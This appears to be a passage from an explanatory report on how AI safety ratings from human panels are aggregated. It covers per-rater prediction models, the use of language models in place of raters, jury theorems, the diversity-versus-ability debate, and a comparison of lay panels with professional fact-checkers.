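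After this filtering, and once the algorithm has subtracted leniency and viewpoint, every remaining rating has about the same influence on a note's score. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose adjusted ratings closely match the scores computed from everyone else's. Dawid–Skene also compares raters with the consensus, but this method accounts for their viewpoints first. In our example, it would treat group B's regular objections mainly as a viewpoint rather than as mistakes. Using 45 million ratings, Goyal and colleagues found that their version needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy. They had no independent record of which notes were good, so they tested it mostly for internal consistency.

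### When the verdict depends on several questions

All the rules so far combine answers to one question. Many policies define harm by several conditions, and the majority answers can then be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a policy defines a reply as harmful if it is both demeaning and aimed at a protected group, and three raters answer as follows.

| | Demeaning? | Aimed at a protected group? | Harmful? |
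|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majority votes on separate questions can contradict each other even when every rater is consistent. Under a policy that counts a reply as harmful if it is demeaning and aimed at a protected group, a majority can think the reply is demeaning, a majority can think it is aimed at a protected group, and a majority can still think it isn't harmful. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Adding raters doesn't remove the problem, since a panel of 300 could divide in the same proportions.

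The developer must either take a majority on each condition and then apply the policy, which makes this reply harmful, or apply the policy to each rater's answers and then take a majority, which makes it acceptable. Counting by condition gives the developer a panel finding on each condition, which it can publish and check as a reason for the verdict and cite if someone appeals. Counting by rater respects the panel's overall opinion. That matters more if the panel has authority over the outcome, because two of the three members would object to a "harmful" verdict given in their name.

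If the conditions are matters of fact, counting by condition also catches more harm. Suppose each rater judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of everything else. When a reply meets both conditions, a panel of three will call it harmful 80% of the time if the developer counts by condition, but only 70% of the time if they count by rater. A rater who misjudges one condition gives the wrong overall answer, but counting by condition still uses their correct judgement of the other. Counting by condition does raise slightly more false alarms. When a reply meets only one condition, it wrongly calls the reply harmful 9% of the time, compared with 7% for counting by rater.

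On many safety forms, including the 16-question DICES form, a "yes" to any question makes a reply unsafe. Suppose three raters fill in such a form for a conversation, and one objects only to misinformation, another only to unfair bias and the third only to political content. All three consider the conversation unsafe, but each of these questions gets two "no" answers and one "yes", so a majority vote on each question rates the conversation safe on every point. If the raters are right that something is wrong and differ only about how to classify it, voting question by question discards a correct judgement that they all share.

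Counting by rater has the opposite weakness, because careless ticks accumulate across questions. If a rater wrongly ticks each of the 16 boxes 2% of the time, that rater will call a harmless conversation unsafe 28% of the time. A majority of three such raters will do so 19% of the time. If the developer first takes a majority on each question, the harmless conversation will be called unsafe 2% of the time.

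Counting by question also lets the developer set a lower threshold for endangering a child than for mild political bias. A developer can partly avoid both weaknesses by counting by question and sending a further reviewer any conversation that most raters call unsafe but for different reasons. To do this, the developer must store each rater's answer to every question and choose the order of counting before seeing the results. Otherwise, in the example of careless ticks, the developer could use the same form and raters to report a harm rate of either 19% or 2% for conversations that contain no harm.

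## Models that predict individual raters instead of one label

Every rule in the previous section uses people's ratings of the item being judged. A safety classifier judges items that nobody has rated, so it can apply these rules only if it predicts how people would rate each item. Most classifiers don't learn to predict this because their developers train them on one label per item, usually the majority's.

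### What majority labels leave out

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined how majority voting affects a classifier. They used HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 social media posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (43%) the only labels they chose were "hateful" and "offensive". An even split across the three possible pairs of labels would have given 33%.

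Workers also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two workers disagreed about one of these boundary posts, their highlights overlapped by more than half in 58% of cases. This suggests that they read the post alike but set different thresholds for hate, which vote counts alone could not show. But with three raters per post and no information about who they were, the researchers couldn't rule out that a particular 2 to 1 split came from one person's misreading, or tell whether the different thresholds were related to the raters' backgrounds.

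They then trained three versions of BERT, an older and fairly small language model.

| Training method | Correct on unanimous posts | Correct on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on a boundary post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Separate output for each rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Much of the drop on disputed posts may come from the test rather than the models. The test counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of the post's three raters. Suppose 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three random raters split 2 to 1 on it, the majority says "hateful" only 60% of the time, so a model that predicted public opinion perfectly would still score just 60%. Muhumuza and colleagues also blame the labels, because no training method helped, and they recommend collecting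 ratings on a graded scale of harm instead of in fixed categories.

Confidence is a fairer test, because a good model should have low confidence on posts that divide people. The version trained on majority labels had the highest confidence when it misclassified boundary posts. A developer who sends low-confidence posts to human moderators would therefore probably miss more of these mistakes with that version than with the others.

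### Training on the split

The usual training method explains this overconfidence. For each item, the developer adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ_k p_k × ln(q_k)

where q_k is the probability that the model gives to answer *k*, and p_k is the target. With a majority label, the target is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the rest. With a soft label, it is the share of raters who chose each answer. The table shows the loss for the flat-Earth reply, which two of three raters called unsafe.

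| Model's probability of "unsafe" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.54 |

The majority label rewards near-certainty. The soft label penalises it heavily, and its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the raters' split.

Three raters give only a crude estimate of opinion on one item, but a model learns from many similar items. If 30% of people would object to each of several thousand similar replies, and three random people rate each one, the soft labels will average 30%. By the earlier calculation, majority verdicts would mark only 22% of the replies harmful, and the model would learn that probability instead. The error grows with larger panels. With 25 raters per reply, a model trained on majority verdicts would learn a probability of about 2%.

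Soft labels are unlikely to change which answer a model ranks first, because the most common answer is usually also the majority's, so it isn't surprising that they didn't raise accuracy on HateXplain. They help a developer who wants to know how many people would object, for instance to set different thresholds for medical advice and crude jokes.

### Predicting each rater

A soft label doesn't show who objects. If a model predicts that 40% of people will call a comment toxic, those people might be scattered across the population or might include nearly everyone whom the comment attacks. The third version of BERT in the HateXplain study had a separate output for each of the 106 workers who had labelled at least 50 training posts. But it averaged all 106 outputs to classify each post, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that this can obscure minority views. This version labelled only 25%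 of the disputed offensive posts correctly, compared with 45% for the version trained on majority labels.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose predicted ratings count. Its dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of the 17,280 raters had rated about 20 comments. Like a film recommender, the model learns a numerical profile for each rater and for each group, then combines these with a representation of the comment's text to predict that rater's score. Unlike a recommended film, a new comment has no ratings, so the model has to rely on how the rater scored comments with similar wording.

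A verdict then takes four steps.

1. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by trait, such as six women and six men.
2. The program randomly draws raters with those traits from the dataset and predicts each one's score for the new comment.
3. It averages the scores to get that jury's decision.
4. It draws many more juries in the same way and returns the median decision, along with how often juries decided differently.

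Repeating the draw prevents a few unusual jurors from deciding the outcome. Gordon and colleagues point out that it gives less protection against errors that affect most jurors. If the model underestimates how strongly Black women object to a certain insult, every jury will share the mistake, and they may agree almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

The developer can also vary the jury by topic, for example by reserving seats for women when a comment concerns women's rights. Another option is to search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. Suppose the model gives members of group A a 30% chance of objecting to a comment and members of group B an 80% chance. On a jury with eight A seats and four B seats, the average chance of objecting is 47%. Moving one seat from A to B raises it to 51%, which would change the verdict if the cutoff is 50%.

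In 2022, jury learning predicted individual ratings on new comments with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicted the same score for everyone. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so groups alone supplied about a third of the overall improvement, and the rest required information about the individual. This fits the result from Orlikowski and colleagues, whose models gained nothing from groups once they had learned from each person's ratings.

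Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to each compose a jury for an imaginary platform. The original pool of raters was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the pool's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The study had no independent standard of toxicity, so it can't show whether the new verdicts were better.

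### Predicting the people a comment targets

Whoever chooses the raters has to recognise whom a comment might hurt, which can require knowledge of slang or history. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) automates this step. One language model predicts which groups a comment could demean. A second predicts each rater's score from the comment and a short written description of the rater's demographics and answers to a survey about life online. The system then reports the predicted scores of raters who belong to the targeted groups, so a developer can see where they differ from the majority.

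A model using the same comments as Gordon and colleagues reduced the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. Across all raters, the error for individual ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.69, without any record of how each person had rated other comments. Developers may not need to ask raters very intrusive questions. A model given only a rater's race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had an error of 0.79, the same as a model given the full demographic profile.

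The method's main weakness is how it handles the targeted groups. In a check of 100 comments, the first model identified exactly the right targets in 58 and at least some of them in 81. The second model predicted transgender raters' scores especially badly, with an error above 1.24 points, which is a serious fault in a system meant to represent people under attack. Since each comment had only five raters, the "average" for a targeted group must often have come from one or two people.

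Predicted scores also don't explain why raters judge an output as they do. The readable rules that Oesterling and colleagues fitted to raters' answers in DICES can help. For example, they showed that some raters objected to a chatbot's follow-up questions, especially when these encouraged the user to discuss controversial topics. A developer could then decide whether to act on that objection, even if a majority verdict would have hidden it.

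### How well a model can know one person

The broadest recent comparison of methods is the Learning With Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tasks, which were to predict how raters would split on an item and to predict each rater's own answer. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase (whether two questions mean the same thing) and inference (whether one statement follows from another), but none was about harm.

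Earlier rounds scored the predicted splits with cross-entropy, which gives a perfect prediction a loss of 0.69 on an evenly split item but zero on a unanimous one. The organisers replaced it with measures on which a perfect prediction always scores zero. Each cell below gives the error of the overall winner, Opt-ICL, then of the best other system, then of a baseline that always predicts the most common answer or split. Scores in different rows or columns use different scales.

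| Judgement | Raters | Error for individuals | Error for the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.289 / 0.300 / 0.316 | 0.422 / 0.428 / 0.518 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 / 0.172 / 0.239 | 0.746 / 0.792 / 1.170 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.119 / 0.080 / 0.362 | 1.200 / 0.983 / 3.231 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.270 / 0.124 / 0.345 | 0.449 / 0.233 / 0.595 |

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning system, a language model trained on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary, then on the competition's own data. For each prediction, the prompt included as many of the rater's past ratings as would fit, typically between 16 and 35. A smaller system called twinhter, built on BERT, had the lowest error on the paraphrase and inference data, where the same four raters had judged every item and explained their answers.

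Past ratings helped predict individual raters far more than demographics did. When Sorensen and Choi cut the prompt to a single past rating, the error for individuals rose on every dataset, for example from 0.156 to 0.185 on sarcasm. Leaving out demographics made a significant difference only on irony, where the error rose from 28.9% to 29.5%.

Individual raters were also hard to predict on the irony task. The winner was wrong about 29% of the time, and it was the only system significantly better than the baseline, which was wrong 32% of the time. Predicting the split among raters went better. The winner's score corresponds to missing the share of people who saw irony by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the baseline. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well these systems predict new raters.

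PluriHarms provides a test closer to AI safety because it contains ratings of harmful prompts. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's average error was about 20 points out of 100 when it was given a person's own ratings, 23 with a written summary of the person's values, 25 with the panel's average ratings, and 26 with no ratings. GPT-5, a newer model, did no better than GPT-4.1 when given the person's own ratings.

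Safety classifiers did much worse on the same prompts. WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts, converted to the lowest and highest scores on the scale, had an error of 40 points, slightly worse than the 39 for random guessing. Using the model's probabilities instead reduced the error to 36, another sign that a yes-or-no verdict discards useful information.

Some of the gain from personalisation may come from learning that some people give higher scores than others. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a fixed adjustment for each rater made a toxicity model far more accurate for individuals. Comparing GPT-4.1 against such an adjustment on PluriHarms would show how much the model had learned about what each person finds harmful, beyond how strict they are. This matters for borderline items because an adjustment for strictness shifts all of a person's scores by the same amount, so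 it can't predict which items will particularly bother them.

### Language models in place of a panel

All these methods need ratings from people. Many developers instead ask a general language model to rate items. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared five language models' ratings of the 350 conversations in the smaller DICES set with ratings from 112 people. GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of people who called each conversation unsafe, higher than the median rater's correlation of 0.51.

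GPT-4 is therefore a good substitute for a single rater but a poor one for a panel. The average of three random people had a correlation of 0.72, and by the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of averages, GPT-4 was equivalent to about one and a half typical raters. The averages of random halves of the panel had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, so noise in the human ratings can't explain much of the difference between GPT-4's ratings and the panel's.

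GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people rated unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice about medical, legal, financial or personal matters. It rated another 21 unsafe that most people rated safe, and 15 of these involved a biased statement, such as a positive stereotype, or a neutral response to a hateful user. A developer who used GPT-4 alone would have applied a laxer policy than the public panel's on advice and a stricter one on stereotypes, perhaps without noticing.

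More recent work on matching a single human label gives similar results. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers several South Asian languages, the average kappa between GPT-4o's safety labels and the human labels was 0.64, or 0.67 with partial credit for near misses. Because a senior reviewer had settled the human labels, these figures measure agreement with a single answer and can't show whether a model captures how people disagree.

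Imitating a particular group is harder. Movva and colleagues found no significant difference in how well GPT-4 matched ten groups defined by race and gender, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed even fairly large differences. They also asked GPT-4 whether White raters or raters from one other group (Black, Asian or Latine) would find a conversation more unsafe. Its answers barely correlated with the real differences.

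Newer models have improved on this only partly. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) prompted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to rate items as people from up to four cultural groups would. On the larger DICES set and one other dataset, both models beat a baseline that called everything unsafe, but they didn't do so consistently on the only dataset with ratings from all four groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduced the DIVE image dataset, tested a small Gemma model. Its ranking of images had a correlation with people's of 0.02 when it wasn't given the raters' demographics and 0.23 when it was, which is still low.

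These are small or older models, and stronger ones may do better. But GPT-5 did not improve on GPT-4.1 in PluriHarms, which suggests that the predictions there were limited by too little information about each person, not by the model's ability.

Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, they used three language models to rate prompts drawn partly from DICES. They report a reliability of 0.87 and low sensitivity to demographics, and conclude that this kind of evaluation can be scalable and "demographically robust". Neither result shows that the models can replace people. Raters can be consistent and still share the same mistake, and if groups of people do judge a prompt differently, a simulated panel whose ratings hardly vary with demographics misses the differences it was supposed to measure.

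### Jurors who were never asked

Even when jury learning predicts votes accurately, the people it simulates don't cast those votes themselves. A model may use someone's ratings of 20 comments to predict their votes on posts they have never seen, for platforms they have never used. They can't explain a vote, change their mind or refuse to take part. If a company then announces that a jury of six women and six men approved its decision, it is claiming support that those people never gave.

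The best reply is that ordinary classifiers do the same thing less openly. A model trained on majority labels also extends old ratings to new posts, and Gordon and colleagues argue that its predictions reflect the views of whichever group was largest. Jury learning at least requires the developer to state whose ratings count. Simulation can also spare members of a targeted community some of the work of rating attacks on it, which Muhumuza and colleagues stress exposes them to repeated slurs and threats.

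How much the objection matters depends on the panel's role. If raters only supply evidence, a predicted rating is weaker evidence than a real one, and the developer can measure how much weaker by asking some real people. If the panel is supposed to have authority, accurate predictions aren't enough, because the people whose votes are predicted haven't actually voted. Jury learning, which Coyne uses as an example of authority, doesn't meet his own conditions because the developer chooses the jury's composition and isn't bound by the result. Searching for the smallest change to the jury that reverses a verdict can help check how fragile the verdict is, but a developer could also use the search to find a respectable-looking jury that gives the desired answer.

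Fleisig, Abebe and Klein say that such modelling is "no substitute for adequate representation" and suggest using it to find items on which a particular community's ratings would be most useful. This is sensible if the model can identify where a community is likely to disagree, but GPT-4 couldn't do that on DICES. A developer who follows this advice should therefore also send real raters a random sample of the items on which the model predicts no disagreement.

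## When diversity should reduce error, in theory

Developers who ask a varied panel of real people, instead of simulating one, usually hope for a more accurate and fairer verdict. Mathematicians and philosophers have offered several reasons to expect greater accuracy. Their arguments apply to questions that have a right answer, such as whether the drug dose in a chatbot's reply is dangerous.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

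Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. An odd number of raters, to avoid ties, choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and the majority decides. The theorem assumes that every rater has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is greater than one half, and that each rater is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these assumptions, larger panels are more likely to reach the correct verdict, and the probability approaches 100% as the panel grows.

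If raters are right 60% of the time, a panel of three reaches the correct verdict 64.8% of the time. All three are right in 21.6% of cases (0.6³), and exactly two are right in 43.2% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The same calculation for larger panels, and for raters who are right only 40% of the time, gives the following results.

| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
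| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 25% | 2% |

When raters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority verdict less accurate. If the experts' labels in DICES were the standard, then on conversations where most raters disagreed with the experts, adding more raters of the same kind would have made the majority more likely to disagree with them.

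The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally accurate, but recruiting for variety may bring in people who know less about the question. Three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. Adding two who are each right 55% of the time reduces this to 84.7%. The two new raters would each have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to improve the panel's accuracy.

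### Errors that raters share

Independence is hard to achieve. Raters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they often share evidence, concepts and working conditions. For example, a reply that gives a dose in an unfamiliar unit may mislead most of a panel.

To see how much this matters, let each rater's error have variance σ², and let *r* be the correlation between any two raters' errors. The sum of *n* errors contains *n* variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging divides the total by n², so

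variance of the average error = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For *m* independent raters, the variance would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal shows that *n* correlated raters are worth

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.1, 100 raters are worth about 9 and 1,000 are worth 9.9. No panel can be worth more than 10, which is 1 / r. But 13 raters with a correlation of 0.02 are worth 10.5, more than any number of raters at 0.1. Diversity therefore helps if it lowers *r*, which it should do when people reason in different ways or draw on different information.

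Demographic variety alone may not lower *r* much, because people from the same group often agree only slightly more than people from different groups. If mixing groups reduced *r* from 0.10 to 0.09, a panel of 100 would be equivalent to ten independent raters instead of nine.

A lower correlation also doesn't guarantee a better majority verdict. Suppose 80% of replies are straightforward, and raters judge them correctly 70% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and raters judge them correctly only 20% of the time. Each rater is then right 60% of the time overall. A panel of three is right 64.8% of the time, exactly as it would be if the raters were independent. A panel of 101 is right about 80% of the time, compared with 98% for independent raters, because it gets nearly all the straightforward replies right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. More generally, according to the Stanford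 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large group can do only as well as the facts available to it allow.

The panel could also include raters from other groups who are just as accurate overall but are misled by a different 20% of replies. The table shows the results for a very large panel with equal numbers from each group.

| Groups on the panel | Average correlation between raters | Replies judged correctly |
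|---|---|---|
| One | 0.17 | 80% |
| Two | 0.06 | 60% |
| Three | 0.03 | Nearly 100% |

With two groups, if a reply misleads either one, only 45% of the panel judges it correctly (the average of 20% in the misled group and 70% in the other), so the majority is wrong. Adding a third group raises the figure to 53%, and the majority is right. The formula for *r* describes how steady an average is, but a majority verdict depends on whether that average is above 50%. A developer who adds one new group and then takes a simple majority could therefore make the panel less accurate, even though its members' errors have become less alike.

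### Page's identity

Many raters give scores or estimates instead of choosing between two answers. The social scientist Scott Page has popularised an identity, often called the diversity prediction theorem, that connects the error of a group's average to the group's diversity.

Let *θ* be the true value, s_i the estimate from rater *i*, and *c* the average of all the estimates. Each rater's error splits into two parts:

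s_i − θ = (s_i − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus the cross term 2(s_i − c)(c − θ). Averaged over all the raters, the cross term is zero, because the differences between the estimates and their own average cancel out. What remains can be rearranged as

(c − θ)² = average of (s_i − θ)² − average of (s_i − c)²

The squared error of the raters' average estimate equals their average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Page calls that variance the group's diversity. Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average estimate is never higher than the raters' average squared error.

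Suppose raters estimate how many users out of 1,000 would come to harm by following a reply's advice, and the truth is 50.

| Estimates | Average | Squared error of the average | Average squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 70 | 55 | 25 | 250 | 225 |
| 40, 70, 100 | 70 | 400 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 40, 70, 30 | 46.7 | 11 | 300 | 289 |

Adding an estimate of either 100 or 30 increases the diversity, but 100 increases the panel's error. The estimate of 30 reduces it because 30 is too low and the existing average was too high. The identity holds in every row, so a developer can't use it to decide which kind of rater to recruit.

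In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) emphasises that diversity and average error both depend on the same estimates, so changing one generally changes the other. Romaniega criticises a lecture in which Page said that a crowd needs low diversity to make a large error. The second row is a counterexample, with both high diversity and a large error. But Romaniega also quotes a book in which Page avoids this mistake and warns that choosing the three most diverse people makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

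The identity is even less informative for yes-or-no ratings. If a share *q* of the panel is right, the variance is q(1 − q), which is highest when the panel is evenly split. As the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 90%, diversity measured by this variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the panel's error also falls.

### Diverse problem-solvers and able ones

The best-known argument for diversity comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They consider people who take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it. In a small example adapted from Romaniega, four drafts of a reply, A to D, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

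| Starting draft | Editor 1 produces | Editor 2 produces |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A |
| B | B | C |
| C | D | C |
| D | D | D |

Editor 1 is better alone, with an average result of 0.75 compared with 0.69 for Editor 2. But Editor 1 gets stuck at B, and a second editor with the same skills would get stuck there too. Editors 1 and 2 together can go from A to B to C to D, so the mixed pair does better than two copies of Editor 1.

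The theorem generalises this case. It assumes that nobody makes a solution worse, that nobody always finds the best one, that for every solution except the best, somebody can move on from it, and that one person has the best average performance. A large enough group drawn at random, with repeats allowed, will then outperform an equally large group of the best performers from an even larger draw. This is because a large enough random group includes everyone needed to reach the best solution, while the group of top performers consists of copies of the single best performer.

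Hong and Page also simulated simple searches for high values among 2,000 points on a circle. Each search rule was an ordered list of three step lengths. With steps of up to 20 points, ten randomly chosen rules used together reached an average value of 96.1, compared with 93.5 for the ten best. With steps of up to 12, the random group's lead was about two points, and it shrank to less than one point when each group had 20 rules. In one typical run, the best single rule scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing rules by ability couldn't have gained much.

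In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem is trivial once its assumptions are clear. The assumptions guarantee that the whole group always succeeds and that the best member sometimes fails, so the group must do better. She compares the random draw to rolling a die. If there are six distinct problem-solvers, 50 rolls will almost certainly pick each of them at least once, while the best 50 of 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be the top performer. An employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant, so Thompson concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring.

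Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published. If drafts B and C are equally good, an editor may replace B with C without improving the draft, and the group may never reach D. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that her mathematical criticisms were "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, and suggested a rule for breaking ties. Romaniega answers that such a rule would choose between B and C but still wouldn't produce D. The theorem does hold if, for every draft except the best, at least one editor can strictly improve it, but the conclusion then follows even more directly from the assumptions.

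The simulations don't depend on copies, so they need a separate answer. Thompson reproduced them and then built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. Each did worse than the median of 200 random groups, which she took to show that randomness, not diversity, explained the result. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity as the explanation and argues that the dispute shows the need for clearer measures of it. The measure Thompson tested compares lists position by position, so the rules (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they use the same three steps. Her test shows that this measure is a poor guide to choosing a group, but some other kind of difference may still have helped the random groups.

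Neither side has shown how often the result would hold outside the model. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence about when it does. Romaniega shows that the theorem is fragile by changing two assumptions. If one member of the diverse group makes just one solution worse, and a disagreement between two members stops the search, an able group can outperform the diverse one.

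A larger problem for rating panels is that the theorem concerns searching for solutions, not voting on them. When Editor 2 turns B into C, Editor 1 recognises the improvement and builds on it, so one person's insight is enough. But if one rater in a panel of 11 notices a danger that the others miss, that rater is outvoted 10 to 1. *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) likewise attributes the gains in problem-solving to combining people's tools, whereas Condorcet's theorem relies on separate mistakes cancelling out.

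The model also requires everyone to agree on which of two solutions is better, as Romaniega points out, so it can't represent a disagreement over values. The model fits red-teaming better than rating, because a tester who finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a bomb has found something useful even if every other tester missed it.

*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* simulated a choice closer to a safety verdict, in which groups decided which of two options scored higher. It found that some conditions favoured diversity and others favoured ability. Duijf notes that researchers had not systematically compared diversity with expertise in small groups that discuss a question and then sort cases into two categories, much as some safety panels do.

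### Harms that only some people notice

Standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know, provides a reason for diversity that does apply to rating. Coyne uses it to argue for a wide range of raters when the panel supplies evidence about harm.

Consider a reply that contains a coded insult. People outside the targeted group recognise it 10% of the time, and members of the group recognise it 90% of the time. A majority of three outsiders will flag the reply about 3% of the time, and a majority of 11 will do so less than once in 1,000. As the panel grows, the share of outsiders who object settles at 10%, so a larger panel of outsiders only becomes more certain of the wrong answer. Statisticians call an error of this kind bias. For independent raters with the same bias,

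expected squared error of the average = bias² + σ² / n

More raters reduce only the second term. Reducing the first requires different raters.

Including affected people isn't enough if the aggregation rule discards their objections. Replacing three of 12 outsiders with members of the targeted group would raise the expected share of objections from 10% to 30%, still short of a majority. The any-group rule would flag the harmful output 97% of the time based on those three members' judgements alone.

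The argument depends on what affected people know, which varies within a group. Recruiting by ethnicity or gender won't help if the recruits have never come across the insult. Hong and Page similarly distinguish differences of identity from differences in how people approach a problem. They think identity may influence approach, but their results concern only differences in approach.

Affected people can also be wrong about harm. People who have often heard an insult may hear it in an innocent phrase, and a rule that lets three people decide would then block a harmless reply. Before giving affected people's ratings extra weight, a developer would need to know how often they object to harmless replies and how many real harms they catch. The argument for a varied panel is strongest for harms that depend on slang, history or experience that outsiders lack. It gives little reason to expect such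 a panel to judge a drug dose better than three pharmacists.

### A standard outside the panel

All these arguments assume that whether an answer is right doesn't depend on the panel's own verdict. Condorcet's *p* is the probability of matching a correct answer, Page's identity measures distance from a true value, and Hong and Page's problem-solvers search for a best solution that already exists. The standpoint argument assumes there is a real harm to notice. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the "main metaphysical assumption" behind such theorems.

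The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that the correct answer must not depend on who joins the group, how they deliberate or how they vote. Norms that a society constructed before the panel began its work could supply that answer, so the condition doesn't require moral truths that hold for all societies. The standard could therefore be a written policy or a population's opinion, as well as a fact of pharmacology.

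The developer has to choose a standard for correct judgements, because the same raters can be right more than half the time by one standard and less than half the time by another. Until the developer chooses, neither the raters' accuracy nor the effect of adding more raters is defined.

The panel's own majority can't serve as the standard of correctness, because at least half the raters agree with it on every item by definition. Condorcet's condition would therefore seem to hold even for raters who answered at random. A panel with the authority to decide what a chatbot may say has no outside standard, so the case for diversity has to rest on fairness instead of accuracy.

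## What happens to verdicts when the panel changes

Changing who sits on a panel usually changes some of its verdicts. Small panels often contradict each other on borderline items by chance, so to show that a new panel judges differently, the developer needs to know how many verdicts would change if they recruited a second panel in the same way as the first. Even then, only a standard outside the panel, such as a fact or a policy, can show whether the new verdicts are more accurate.

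### Lay panels and professional fact-checkers

News stories make a good test because professionals can research whether the stories are true. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The lay raters, 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk, judged accuracy from only the headline and opening lines. The average rating of a small, politically balanced lay panel correlated with the fact-checkers' average rating as strongly as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

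A high correlation with the average of three fact-checkers is slightly easier to reach than one with a single fact-checker, because the average is steadier. If any two fact-checkers' ratings had a correlation of 0.6, a fourth fact-checker's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.7 with the average of the other three. A lay panel whose correlation with that average was 0.6 would do slightly worse than the fourth fact-checker, which is still a strong result for people who did no research. MIT News puts the cost at about $0.90 per story.

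The comparison with professionals doesn't show whether political balance helped or whether averaging many ratings was enough. A simple model can separate the two effects. Suppose raters score an article's accuracy out of 100. Members of one party score it 10 points too high and members of the other 10 points too low, and each person's own error typically adds 20 points in either direction. The table shows the typical error of the panel's average if the population is evenly divided between the parties.

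| Panel | 10 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| All from one party | 11.8 points | 10.0 points |
| Drawn at random | 7.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Five or 500 from each party | 6.3 points | 0.6 points |

Adding raters to the one-party panel can't remove the bias its members share. But a random panel usually includes both parties, and 12 or 13 raters drawn at random do about as well as ten chosen by quota. In this model, balancing the panel by party mainly helps a developer who would otherwise recruit from one side.

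The model also assumes that the right answer lies midway between the parties. Allen and colleagues found that people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed more with the fact-checkers, so a panel of Democrats might have matched the professionals at least as well as a balanced panel did. Balance may instead have served to make the verdict harder to dismiss for people who distrust fact-checkers because they suspect them of liberal bias.

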